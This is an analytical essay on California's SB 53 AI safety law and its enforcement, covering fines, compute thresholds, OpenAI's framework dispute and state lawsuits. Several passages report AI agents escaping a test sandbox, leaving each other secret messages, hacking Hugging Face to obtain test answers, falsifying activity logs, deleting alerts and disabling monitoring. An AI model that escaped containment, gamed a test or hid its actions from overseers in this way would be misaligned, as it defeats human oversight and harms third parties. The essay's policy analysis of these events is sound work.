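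One remedy would be to lower the compute threshold. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for federal AI safety legislation in late November 2026, and David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations could burden smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that this is about a hundredth of the computation associated with leading models. Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakened that comparison, because some leading models evidently use far less computation than Sacks assumed. Combining a lower threshold with SB 53's revenue test would also spare small companies the heavier duties.

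The California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, with its first report due by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will cover it, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A test based on training computation does well on the first two criteria but poorly on the third. The commenter Vladimir Nesov wrote that he had estimated Anthropic's Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 operations, but now thinks several of them were below the law's threshold of 10^26. A well-informed outsider could therefore be wrong about whether the law covered a model.

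Tests of a finished model's capabilities would indicate its danger better than the amount of computation used to train it, but a developer could not know the results before training. Kaplan recommends combining such tests with measures of how well a model evades monitoring and how much AI contributes to developing new systems. He proposed this for pacing AI development, not for SB 53, but it would suit a law that used computation to decide which developers must test and the results to decide what they must do next.

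The department can only recommend a change, and the legislature would have to enact it. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, but legislators removed that power. They may have wanted to stop an official from expanding the law without a vote. The drawback is that a definition based on 2025 technology may last for years.

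### What a fine of $1 million adds

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about ten and a half minutes, while one just above the $500 million revenue threshold takes about 17 and a half hours. Relative to revenue, the fine is therefore about a hundred times larger for the smallest companies subject to it.

Delaying a model can easily cost more than the fine. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue earns roughly $960 million a week. If postponing a release by a week reduced that week's revenue by only 1 percent, the company would lose $9.6 million, nearly ten times the maximum fine for a single violation. In purely financial terms, it would do better to release the model and pay the fine, even if it were certain to be caught.

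Repeated violations could increase the total penalty, but SB 53 does not define what counts as a separate violation. A company that skipped a promised test on ten models might face ten fines, or $10 million. If a court treated each day as a new violation, a year-long breach could cost $365 million, which is still only 0.7 percent of $50 billion. A court might reasonably count each day that a required report is missing, but daily counting would be harder to justify for a single test that the company should have run before release.

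Litigation may worry a company more than the fine. In a lawsuit, the attorney general could demand test records and internal messages and question executives under oath. A court could then rule that the company had broken its promise. Corporate customers and investors would probably take that ruling more seriously than an accusation from a campaign group. The company could avoid much of this by settling early, though, and a few million dollars would be a low price for keeping its internal messages private.

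Publicity also depends on someone discovering the violation. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on critical safety incidents, but it must combine and anonymize the information, so legislators might learn that incidents are becoming more common but not which developers had them. SB 53 also gives the attorney general no power to withdraw a dangerous model or stop its training, so a company that loses in court can keep selling the model unless another law prevents it.

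### Why California chose "trust but verify"

In 2024 the California legislature passed a much more demanding bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, undergo annual outside audits and be able to shut the models down promptly. It would also have made developers liable for catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to Tran, Newsom objected that the bill would impose blanket restrictions on frontier AI and was out of step with the pace of the technology.

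SB 1047 was better designed in one respect. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a state agency could have reset the computation threshold by regulation from 2027. The bill would also have covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the extra training exceeded the agency's limit and cost more than $10 million. But it still used the scale of training to identify dangerous models. Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was not a 10^26 model and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (quoted in Willison, 2025).

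After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for recommendations. Their June 2025 report proposed a "trust but verify" approach, and the next month Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that SB 53 would build on it. Marta Ziosi and twelve co-authors explain the reasoning in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. If the state regulates too early, it may lock in rules that don't work, and if it waits too long, people may get hurt. Companies understand their models best, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and requires them to disclose evidence. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims and use what they learn to write better laws.

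Critics argue that the law relies much more on trust than on verification. Felix Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that developers write most of the disclosures themselves and that no law sets a safety standard a model must meet before release. SB 53 doesn't require an audit, and it assigns no official to compare a company's conduct with its framework. The state depends on whistleblowers, incident reports and inconsistencies that outsiders notice in published documents. An earlier version of the bill would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that industry lobbying had weakened the law.

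Ziosi and co-authors defend SB 53 as "a critical first step" but accept that California needs better ways to evaluate models and obtain information about serious incidents. One co-author now works for Anthropic and another for the Office of Emergency Services. Reason Foundation, in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, defends the limited scope but says the law's value depends on how the state carries it out and whether it keeps updating the definition of "frontier". The law can also be defended on political grounds, since a stricter bill might have failed as SB 1047 did. OpenAI, Meta and Google lobbied against even this version, and Anthropic was the only major developer to support it openly.

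I find the defence persuasive as a reason to have passed SB 53, but less so as a reason to leave it alone.

The law is supposed to produce evidence for better rules, but a company that has broken its promises is the least likely to volunteer evidence that it did. A modest audit requirement would have tested companies' claims without prescribing how they build their models.

In August 2026, after its own models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November the state published recommendations that would bring back much of what Newsom had vetoed. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists state-set baseline standards, compulsory independent testing during training, development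 and deployment, and the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It also proposes a power to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors.

These remain recommendations. Moses notes that new California laws usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators agree to act sooner or the state acts another way, such as by executive order. A bill passed in 2027 would normally apply from January 2028. Until then, developers would continue to write the promises that SB 53 enforces.

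## The first year of SB 53 and two disputes over compliance

Anthropic published its framework for SB 53, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and the risk that an AI sabotages its developer's work or escapes its control. Anthropic predicted that SB 53 would stop developers from quietly abandoning their safety commitments. Two months later, it dropped its own commitment to pause unilaterally and published an explanation. SB 53 did not require the explanation because the commitment was in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which is separate and voluntary.

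OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, nearly five months after SB 53 took effect. The framework describes many of the same dangers as the company's older Preparedness Framework, but in it OpenAI promises less about what it will do when a model becomes dangerous.

| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts as severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
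| Models covered | Any that might plausibly cross a threshold, including important agents used only inside OpenAI | Those the Californian and European laws cover, mostly after release |
| Political and social manipulation | Left out | Included, but the approach is "exploratory" |
| A model that can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | "High": OpenAI lists the kinds of safeguard it requires | "Tier 2": no safeguards specific to the tier |
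| A model that can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets | "Critical": halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | "Tier 3": no halt specific to the tier |

The new framework thus covers a wider range of harms. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but OpenAI decides what is acceptable. The company also identifies this document, rather than the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under SB 53.

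Other companies' documents have similar weaknesses. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers published fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached, but that these still had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds or independent audits, neither of which SB 53 requires.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

In early February 2026, before it had written the new framework, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first model the company treated as High for cyberattacks. The model reached the warning level on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests. On one, which simulates attacks on a computer network, it completed 80 percent of the scenarios, compared with 53 percent for its predecessor. OpenAI was not certain that the model was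 High but could not rule it out, so it treated the model as High as a precaution.

The Preparedness Framework lists what OpenAI must do once a model reaches the High level for cyberattacks. One item requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" when the company uses the model in a "large-scale internal deployment", and cites an appendix on them. These safeguards are meant to stop a model that works against its developer, for instance by deceiving staff or disabling the software that monitors it. They matter for internal use because a company's own AI agents may have access to its code and computers.

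The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and had therefore broken SB 53, which requires a company to follow its own framework. The group argued that the model's High rating was enough to require the safeguards. OpenAI replied that they are necessary only if a model also has "long-range autonomy", roughly the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. It argued that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, so the requirement did not apply. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company was confident it had complied (*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, 2026).

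OpenAI also conceded, in a note in the system card, that it had "recently realized" its framework's wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that any model rated High for cyberattacks needed the safeguards. It promised to make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions.

### Which reading fits the text better

OpenAI can point to a phrase in the same row of the framework's table. According to the risk description there, a model with hacking ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy could get around the company's monitoring and so undermine its control of every other risk. If the safeguards exist to prevent this, requiring them only for models with both abilities would make sense. The framework's separate entry on long-range autonomy also calls for a report on misalignment safeguards, which suggests that OpenAI had connected those safeguards with long-range autonomy.

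But the column that lists the requirements does not mention autonomy, though it does include other conditions. It requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment and safeguards against misalignment only for large-scale internal deployment, so OpenAI evidently could write conditions into this column when it wanted to.

The appendix cited in the disputed sentence is a bigger problem for OpenAI. It lists several claims the company could use to show that its misalignment safeguards are good enough. One is that the model cannot act autonomously, with a test of long-range autonomy as the suggested evidence. The framework therefore treats a lack of autonomy as a way to meet the requirement. On OpenAI's reading, the requirement would never apply to a model without autonomy, so this part of the appendix would have little purpose for cyberattacks. OpenAI calls the appendix illustrative,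 which weakens the argument somewhat, but the appendix is still the best evidence of what the sentence meant when the company wrote it.

This matters because a company that has to meet the requirement must produce evidence, and OpenAI did not have much. It acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies, such as TerminalBench, which measures how well a model completes command-line tasks. The spokesperson said internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the conclusion. The company also monitored its staff's use of the model, but only after the fact, and it admitted that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal deployment.

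The evidence on the model's autonomy was mixed. Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, found that it solved none of the challenges designed to measure whether a model can plan and carry out multi-stage attacks. But OpenAI wrote that its network simulation results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one scenario the model set off alarms, found a key left in a log, and used it to delete the alerts. The US government's AI testing centre reported that the model was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. The Midas Project added that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already topped global rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

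OpenAI also handled its uncertainty about the two abilities differently. It treated the model as High for cyberattacks because it could not rule this out, but treated it as lacking autonomy even though it had no reliable test for autonomy. The two abilities also overlap. A model can qualify as High by automating a cyberattack from start to finish, and OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy gives a cyberattack without human direction as its example. A model can also qualify by finding and exploiting software flaws, which might require less autonomy, but OpenAI said it could not rule out either route.

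The text therefore supports the Midas Project's reading better, although OpenAI's is not absurd. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis written before the dispute, reached the Midas Project's reading in a footnote but added the word "probably". Its author had no stake in the later argument, so the footnote is decent evidence both of what the sentence seemed to mean and of how unclear it was. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, however, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

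A court would have to interpret the disputed sentence and also decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex met SB 53's compute threshold. The system card does not give the amount of computation used to train the model, which may have fallen below the threshold. OpenAI could also argue that the table offers "guidelines", the word used in its heading, though the disputed item begins with "Require".

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public action against OpenAI over the model is known to have followed.

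SB 53 lets a company amend its own framework, so OpenAI could easily have added the words "if the model also has long-range autonomy" before releasing the model, and the Midas Project would have had no case. Tyler Johnston, who founded the group, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" for this reason. OpenAI instead used the model's system card to explain what it had meant. If a developer can decide what a loosely worded promise means after the fact, the promise does little to constrain it, even when the law makes it binding.

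OpenAI's May framework does not repeat the disputed requirement. The omission cannot excuse a violation in February, but it would make a similar accusation about a later model much harder to prove.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had told them to hack, but only inside the test, which ran in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models got out of the environment, worked out that Hugging Face, the company that hosts AI models and data, might have the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to look for them.

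The models were working as agents, copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own. According to Mission Local, METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents discovered a message board where they could leave each other secret messages, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents also falsified parts of their activity logs.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. On 16 July it announced that it had been the target of more than 17,000 automated actions. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own test until days after Hugging Face had stopped it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models in the test included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased one. The day before OpenAI admitted its role, it disclosed that a different unreleased model had also escaped a closed environment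 and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

The attack revived the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026) reported that some experts again doubted whether OpenAI had put the required misalignment safeguards in place. OpenAI would find it much harder this time to argue that its models lacked autonomy, since they had just attacked another company without anyone directing them. It might still argue that a test is not a "large-scale internal deployment".

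By then, however, the Frontier Governance Framework was OpenAI's framework under SB 53. The closest it comes to a relevant promise is a statement in a list of security measures that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in closed environments with limited outside connections. A group of state attorneys general later complained that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General (2026)). That may be a serious failure of care, but OpenAI did use a closed environment, and its framework did not promise that the environment would contain its models. A developer can therefore follow its framework and still lose control of its models.

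### Why OpenAI did not have to report it

California's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports that SB 53 requires. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold".

Three of the four kinds of incident in the law clearly did not apply, because they require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and nobody is known to have been hurt. KQED explained the decision by saying that the law covers only such incidents and excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That explanation omits the fourth kind, which requires no injury and is the only one with an exclusion for tests.

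The fourth kind covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The deception does not count if it happens during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and it must also show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The matching definition for whistleblowers in section 1107 of the California Labor Code also includes the second condition.

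Whether the attack fits depends on three questions:

- *Did the models deceive OpenAI to get around its monitoring?* Falsifying activity logs looks like exactly that.
- *Was OpenAI's test designed to elicit this behavior?* The test was designed to elicit hacking. If "this behavior" means deceiving the developer, which is the most natural reading, the exclusion doesn't apply merely because the models were being tested. The state could reply that OpenAI had removed the filters and asked for aggressive hacking, so attempts to defeat its controls were part of what the test was bound to produce.
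- *Did the deception demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe?* Stealing the answers to a test is a long way from the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage that SB 53 counts as catastrophic. But the law asks about risk rather than actual harm, and hundreds of agents that jointly attack a company while hiding their tracks are worrying evidence about what similar models could do with a worse goal.

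The state's best defence rests on the last question. The state's decision was reasonable, but the law's text did not compel it, and a cautious developer could have reported the attack anyway. The investigators published the evidence of falsified logs in late August, after the hearing, so Snow may not have known about it when he spoke. The office did not change its position afterwards. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company".

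The limit is sensible, since an office that receives a report of every minor breach may overlook the serious ones. But this attack was one of the first known cases of AI models escaping their developer and attacking another company on their own. A reporting duty that doesn't cover it probably won't cover most of the warnings that come before a disaster, because they usually do little harm.

The public learned about the attack because Hugging Face caught it and OpenAI chose to disclose its part. Other incidents might stay secret. Reuters later linked OpenAI to a May attack that the company had not disclosed, in which agents took over a German website. Anthropic and Meta also announced that their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Mission Local reports that SB 53 covered none of these cases. California requires a hacked company to disclose a data breach,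 as KQED points out, but has no similar rule for a developer whose AI did the hacking.

Even a reportable incident might not become public. The law, as published by CounselStack, allows but does not require the Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general to pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Before doing so, they must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. If the Hugging Face attack had been reported, a few officials would have learned of it, and they might have told legislators.

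### The August hearing and the law that Newsom vetoed

This secrecy helps to explain why Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee and is responsible for overseeing the law, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", seven months after it took effect. She did not accuse any company of a particular violation. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but hardly anyone outside the company can check whether it follows the framework.

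Bauer-Kahan also said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds for reporting an incident when legislators passed it. Legislators had written the reporting duty for dangers they expected later. A high initial threshold spares companies paperwork over trivial events, but the legislature then has to lower it quickly when models become more dangerous, and legislation is normally slow.

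Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, argued that the earlier bill would have worked better. "I believe this incident would have been covered by SB 1047", he told Mission Local, because that bill included several ways for an event to trigger the state's involvement.

The text of SB 1047 mostly supports his claim. The bill would have required a developer to report an AI safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of it. Its definition of an incident included a model autonomously doing something no user had requested, and a critical failure of the controls on a model. Both descriptions fit the Hugging Face attack well. The definition did not require death or injury, and it did not exclude incidents during tests.

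OpenAI might still have disputed whether SB 1047 covered the models, because the bill applied only to those that had cost more than $100 million to train and exceeded its limit on computation. The incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI could have argued, much as it could under SB 53, that a raid on a company's database to cheat in a test fell far short of this standard. Wiener is probably right that SB 1047 would have required a report, since an attack by hundreds of escaped agents is good evidence of increased risk, but his claim is less certain than he made it sound.

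It is harder to know whether SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. Calvin argued that its mandatory audits and duty to take precautions could have helped prevent such incidents. An auditor might have asked how OpenAI knew its test environment was isolated. But the audits would have been annual, and auditors would mainly have checked whether the company was following its own safety plan, so they could easily have missed a flaw that OpenAI had also missed.

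Newsom's office dismissed the criticism. A spokesperson said that the governor had signed SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". In November the state proposed strengthening the law, which suggests that his administration had by then accepted that it needed updating.

### No known penalty

As of early December 2026, the attorney general is not known to have sought a fine from any developer under SB 53. His office keeps its investigations confidential, so it could be preparing a case. Eleven months is also a short time to investigate and sue a company. The absence of a penalty is therefore weak evidence that the companies complied, and only slightly stronger evidence that the state is reluctant to enforce the law.

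California was also still working out how to apply SB 53. In November, Ziosi and co-authors listed the choices the state faced, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. An attorney general would have a stronger case that a framework is too vague if the state had first explained how much detail it expects.

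Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. He can also use other laws, and SB 53 may not be his best option because the Office of Emergency Services has already said the attack was not reportable and OpenAI's framework promised little about containment. Attorneys general in other states cannot use SB 53. In August, a coalition of them demanded information from OpenAI and said it may have broken state and federal laws, including consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

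## Lawsuits over safety claims under older laws

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. He relied on California's unfair competition law, which bans deceptive and unfair business practices, and its public nuisance law, which dates from 1872. Neither law mentions AI or requires a company to have a safety framework.

A published framework can still become evidence under both. It is the company's own account of how it behaves, so if the company behaves differently, the framework helps prove that it misled people. The framework also shows which dangers the company knew about and which precautions it thought necessary, so the company can't easily claim ignorance.

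American regulators have long used privacy policies in the same way. No general federal law required websites to have one, but from the late 1990s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the national ban on deceptive business practices, took action against companies that broke their published policies. Facebook accepted an FTC order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated the order.

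### From investigation to lawsuit

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July. Bonta had opened a formal investigation by early September and served a subpoena on the company at the end of that month, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). California's attorney general can issue a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony, before suing anybody, and can ask a judge to enforce it if the company refuses to comply. Bonta sued about seven weeks after serving the subpoena.

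The investigation produced at least one fact that OpenAI's published reports had not. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of these incidents may have been trivial, but Bonta describes one in which agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

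He also accuses the company of obstructing his inquiry. He alleges that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is true, the company gave him a count of the incidents but little of the evidence he would need to judge them. The lawsuit gives him another chance to get that evidence, because a civil case allows him to demand documents and question people under oath.

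OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the attack, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. His claim that the problem is common has some support. METR has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, as Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. But if the danger is widespread, it is also foreseeable, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI foresaw it. No court has yet ruled on his allegations.

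The suit does not allege a violation of SB 53. The complaint's title page cites only the unfair competition and nuisance statutes, and Vinyas's (2026) summary of the whole complaint, in *Vinyas's Shortform*, lists no such violation. Bonta could probably have included one, since the unfair competition law lets the state treat a breach of almost any other law as unfair competition. But a misleading statement about ordinary security is enough under the unfair competition law, while SB 53's ban on false statements covers only catastrophic risk. To use SB 53, he would have had to connect OpenAI's weak containment to mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

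### Proving deception

A deception case starts with a public statement specific enough to be false. A court may well dismiss a company's claim that safety is "core to our mission" as ordinary self-praise, but if the company says it tested a model in a sealed environment under constant monitoring, someone can check that against what happened. Bonta alleges that OpenAI made specific claims like this, assuring the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to stop them from breaking out.

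Companies can also be sued over statements outside advertisements. In 2002 California's Supreme Court held that press releases and letters in which Nike defended working conditions in its suppliers' factories could count as commercial speech. The state's unfair competition law therefore applied to them. Safety frameworks and system cards also reassure customers about a company's conduct. OpenAI could answer that they contribute to public debate about AI, which the US Constitution protects more strongly than advertising.

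The state must then prove that the company's practice differed from the statement. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, removed protections from the models it was testing, and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. According to Boone, Bonta also cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The timing of such a discovery matters, because a company that promises good monitoring in May and finds a flaw in October has not necessarily misled anyone, unless it already had reason to doubt its monitoring or repeated the promise after finding the flaw.

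Next, the state must show that the statement was likely to mislead the public. It does not have to find a person who believed the statement or prove that OpenAI intended to deceive, whereas a private claimant under the same law must have lost money or property as a result. Showing that the public was likely to be misled is probably the hardest step for Bonta. ChatGPT subscribers care whether it works and keeps their data safe, but few can have chosen it because of how OpenAI isolates unreleased models. His best answer may be that businesses consider security when they choose a supplier, and that a developer unable to contain its own agents is a risk to its customers too.

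Vinyas describes a second theory of deception in the complaint. The agents got into other organizations' systems by impersonating users and using stolen or falsified credentials, and Bonta treats this as deceptive conduct by OpenAI, regardless of what the company told anyone. If the court agrees, a developer could be liable for deceptive actions by its agents even if no employee deceived anyone.

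Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices he objects to, return money it gained through them, surrender the profits, and pay civil penalties and the state's legal fees. The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, together they could owe at most $400,000 (80 × $2,500 × 2), which is less than a single maximum fine under SB 53. If it instead counted one violation for every Californian who saw a misleading statement, and a million people had seen one, each defendant could owe up to $2.5 billion.

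Courts have sometimes counted each deceptive communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 communications. A large developer could therefore face much higher penalties under the unfair competition law than under SB 53, but nobody can say how much higher until a judge decides what counts as a violation.

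### Public nuisance

A public nuisance endangers the health of a considerable number of people at once, or interferes with their property or comfort, in a way that is substantial and unreasonable. The traditional example is a factory that fills a neighbourhood with smoke. The factory's owner can be liable without ever having claimed that the air was clean, and an AI developer could likewise be liable without having published anything about safety.

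Bonta has to show that OpenAI's testing is this kind of danger. As far as anyone knows, the attacks reached a limited number of organizations, which can sue for their own losses, so he emphasizes what might happen next. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that the complaint raises the prospect of agents interfering with power grids, hospitals and financial institutions. The case may depend on whether a court accepts a risk to nearly everyone with an internet connection in place of actual harm to many people.

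OpenAI can also argue that its testing was reasonable. Developers test whether models can hack to learn which safeguards to build, and a nuisance ruling that discouraged such tests would leave the public worse off. Bonta has, in effect, replied that he objects to how OpenAI ran the tests. At a press conference he compared the company to the makers of cars and toys, who must not "build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards".

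Courts disagree on what nuisance law covers. Local governments in California used it to sue companies that had promoted lead paint while knowing it was dangerous, and won money to remove the paint from old houses. They settled for $305 million in 2019, 19 years after the first complaint. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids because it thought nuisance law was unsuited to the sale of a lawful product. OpenAI's case differs from both because Bonta objects to what the company itself did, not to how customers used its products.

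If the plaintiff wins, the court can order OpenAI to "abate" the nuisance, that is, remove the danger. Vinyas calls the requested order "somewhat underspecified". A judge with no expertise in AI would have to decide how well a test environment must be sealed and how closely staff must watch it. OpenAI's own safety documents are the obvious place to look for a standard, so a plan the company wrote voluntarily could become the basis of a court order.

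This could take years. In a reply to Vinyas, Garrett Baker doubted that the suit would move fast enough to matter unless the state asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case is pending.

### Florida, the other states and the FTC

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June, before the Hugging Face attack. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) is mostly about ChatGPT's alleged effects on its users, such as encouraging suicide and helping people who planned mass shootings. Florida's claim fits the traditional pattern of consumer deception better than California's, because OpenAI made the disputed statements about a product to the people who use it. The complaint quotes OpenAI's assurances to parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, which parents may well have relied on, and then describes alleged harm to young users.

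Florida is also suing Sam Altman personally. Its lawyers argue that he directed the company's safety policies, approved the features it released and profited from them. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten claims, including negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, and reports that the state is seeking civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Penalties may worry an executive who has to pay them himself, even if the company could easily afford them.

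After the attack, the Iowa Attorney General and 14 colleagues wrote to Altman on 3 August. They told him to preserve eleven categories of records, including OpenAI's procedures for safe testing and any concerns its staff had raised about safeguards. OpenAI could face sanctions in a later lawsuit if it destroyed these records. They also demanded that OpenAI not punish whistleblowers, and that it stop all internal tests that prompt its models to carry out advanced hacking until it could show it ran such tests responsibly.

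That last demand conflicts with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which the company uses such tests to check whether a model has become dangerous. If OpenAI had obeyed the attorneys general in full, it might have had to stop releasing models or release them without the tests it had promised. The company was free to refuse because the letter was not a court order. The letter may have contributed to OpenAI's pauses in training that month, although the company did not give it as a reason.

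Several of the states then used their formal powers. Alabama issued a subpoena in August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). On 14 October eight states, six of which had signed the August letter, filed separate suits in their own courts. Like Florida, they focus on children and misled consumers, but some go beyond compensation. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some seek to restrict the development of self-improving AI unless OpenAI can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values. No American legislature has imposed such a condition, and a judge may hesitate to create one under a consumer protection law. OpenAI answered that it had added parental controls and other protections for young users, and would work with the states on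 industry-wide policies.

The federal government has been less active in public. In July 2023 the Washington Post reported that the FTC was investigating whether OpenAI had harmed consumers through unfair or deceptive practices, and had sent the company a 20-page demand for records that included questions about how it handled its models' risks. The FTC has not announced any charges from that inquiry. Even if it proved deception, it generally could not fine a company for a first offence. It would normally obtain an order and seek penalties only if the company violated it, as the FTC did with Facebook.

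### Promises made directly to attorneys general

In October 2025 OpenAI made commitments on safety to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who in return agreed not to go to court to block its reorganization. OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, while a non-profit remained in control. The two attorneys general could have challenged the plan because they supervise charities, and OpenAI is based in California and incorporated in Delaware.

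The most important provisions concerned OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the non-profit. The committee reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models, and it can require further safeguards or stop a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair cannot sit on the board of the for-profit company. That company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions.

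These commitments are stronger than the same words would be in a safety framework, because OpenAI made them to officials who can take it to court and it can't quietly rewrite them. A state enforcing them would need to prove only that OpenAI had broken them, not that anyone had been misled. Bonta also knew the company well by the time of the attack. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarizing a Politico report, quotes him as saying that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start".

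Yet he did not make these commitments a ground of his lawsuit. One likely reason is that they mostly govern who makes decisions at OpenAI and include little on how well a test environment must be sealed. The committee can stop a release, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a test. The commitments also depend on committee members being willing to use their powers, and outsiders rarely learn whether they have. No other leading developer has had to make a similar bargain, since none has restructured a charity of this size.

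### What companies tell investors

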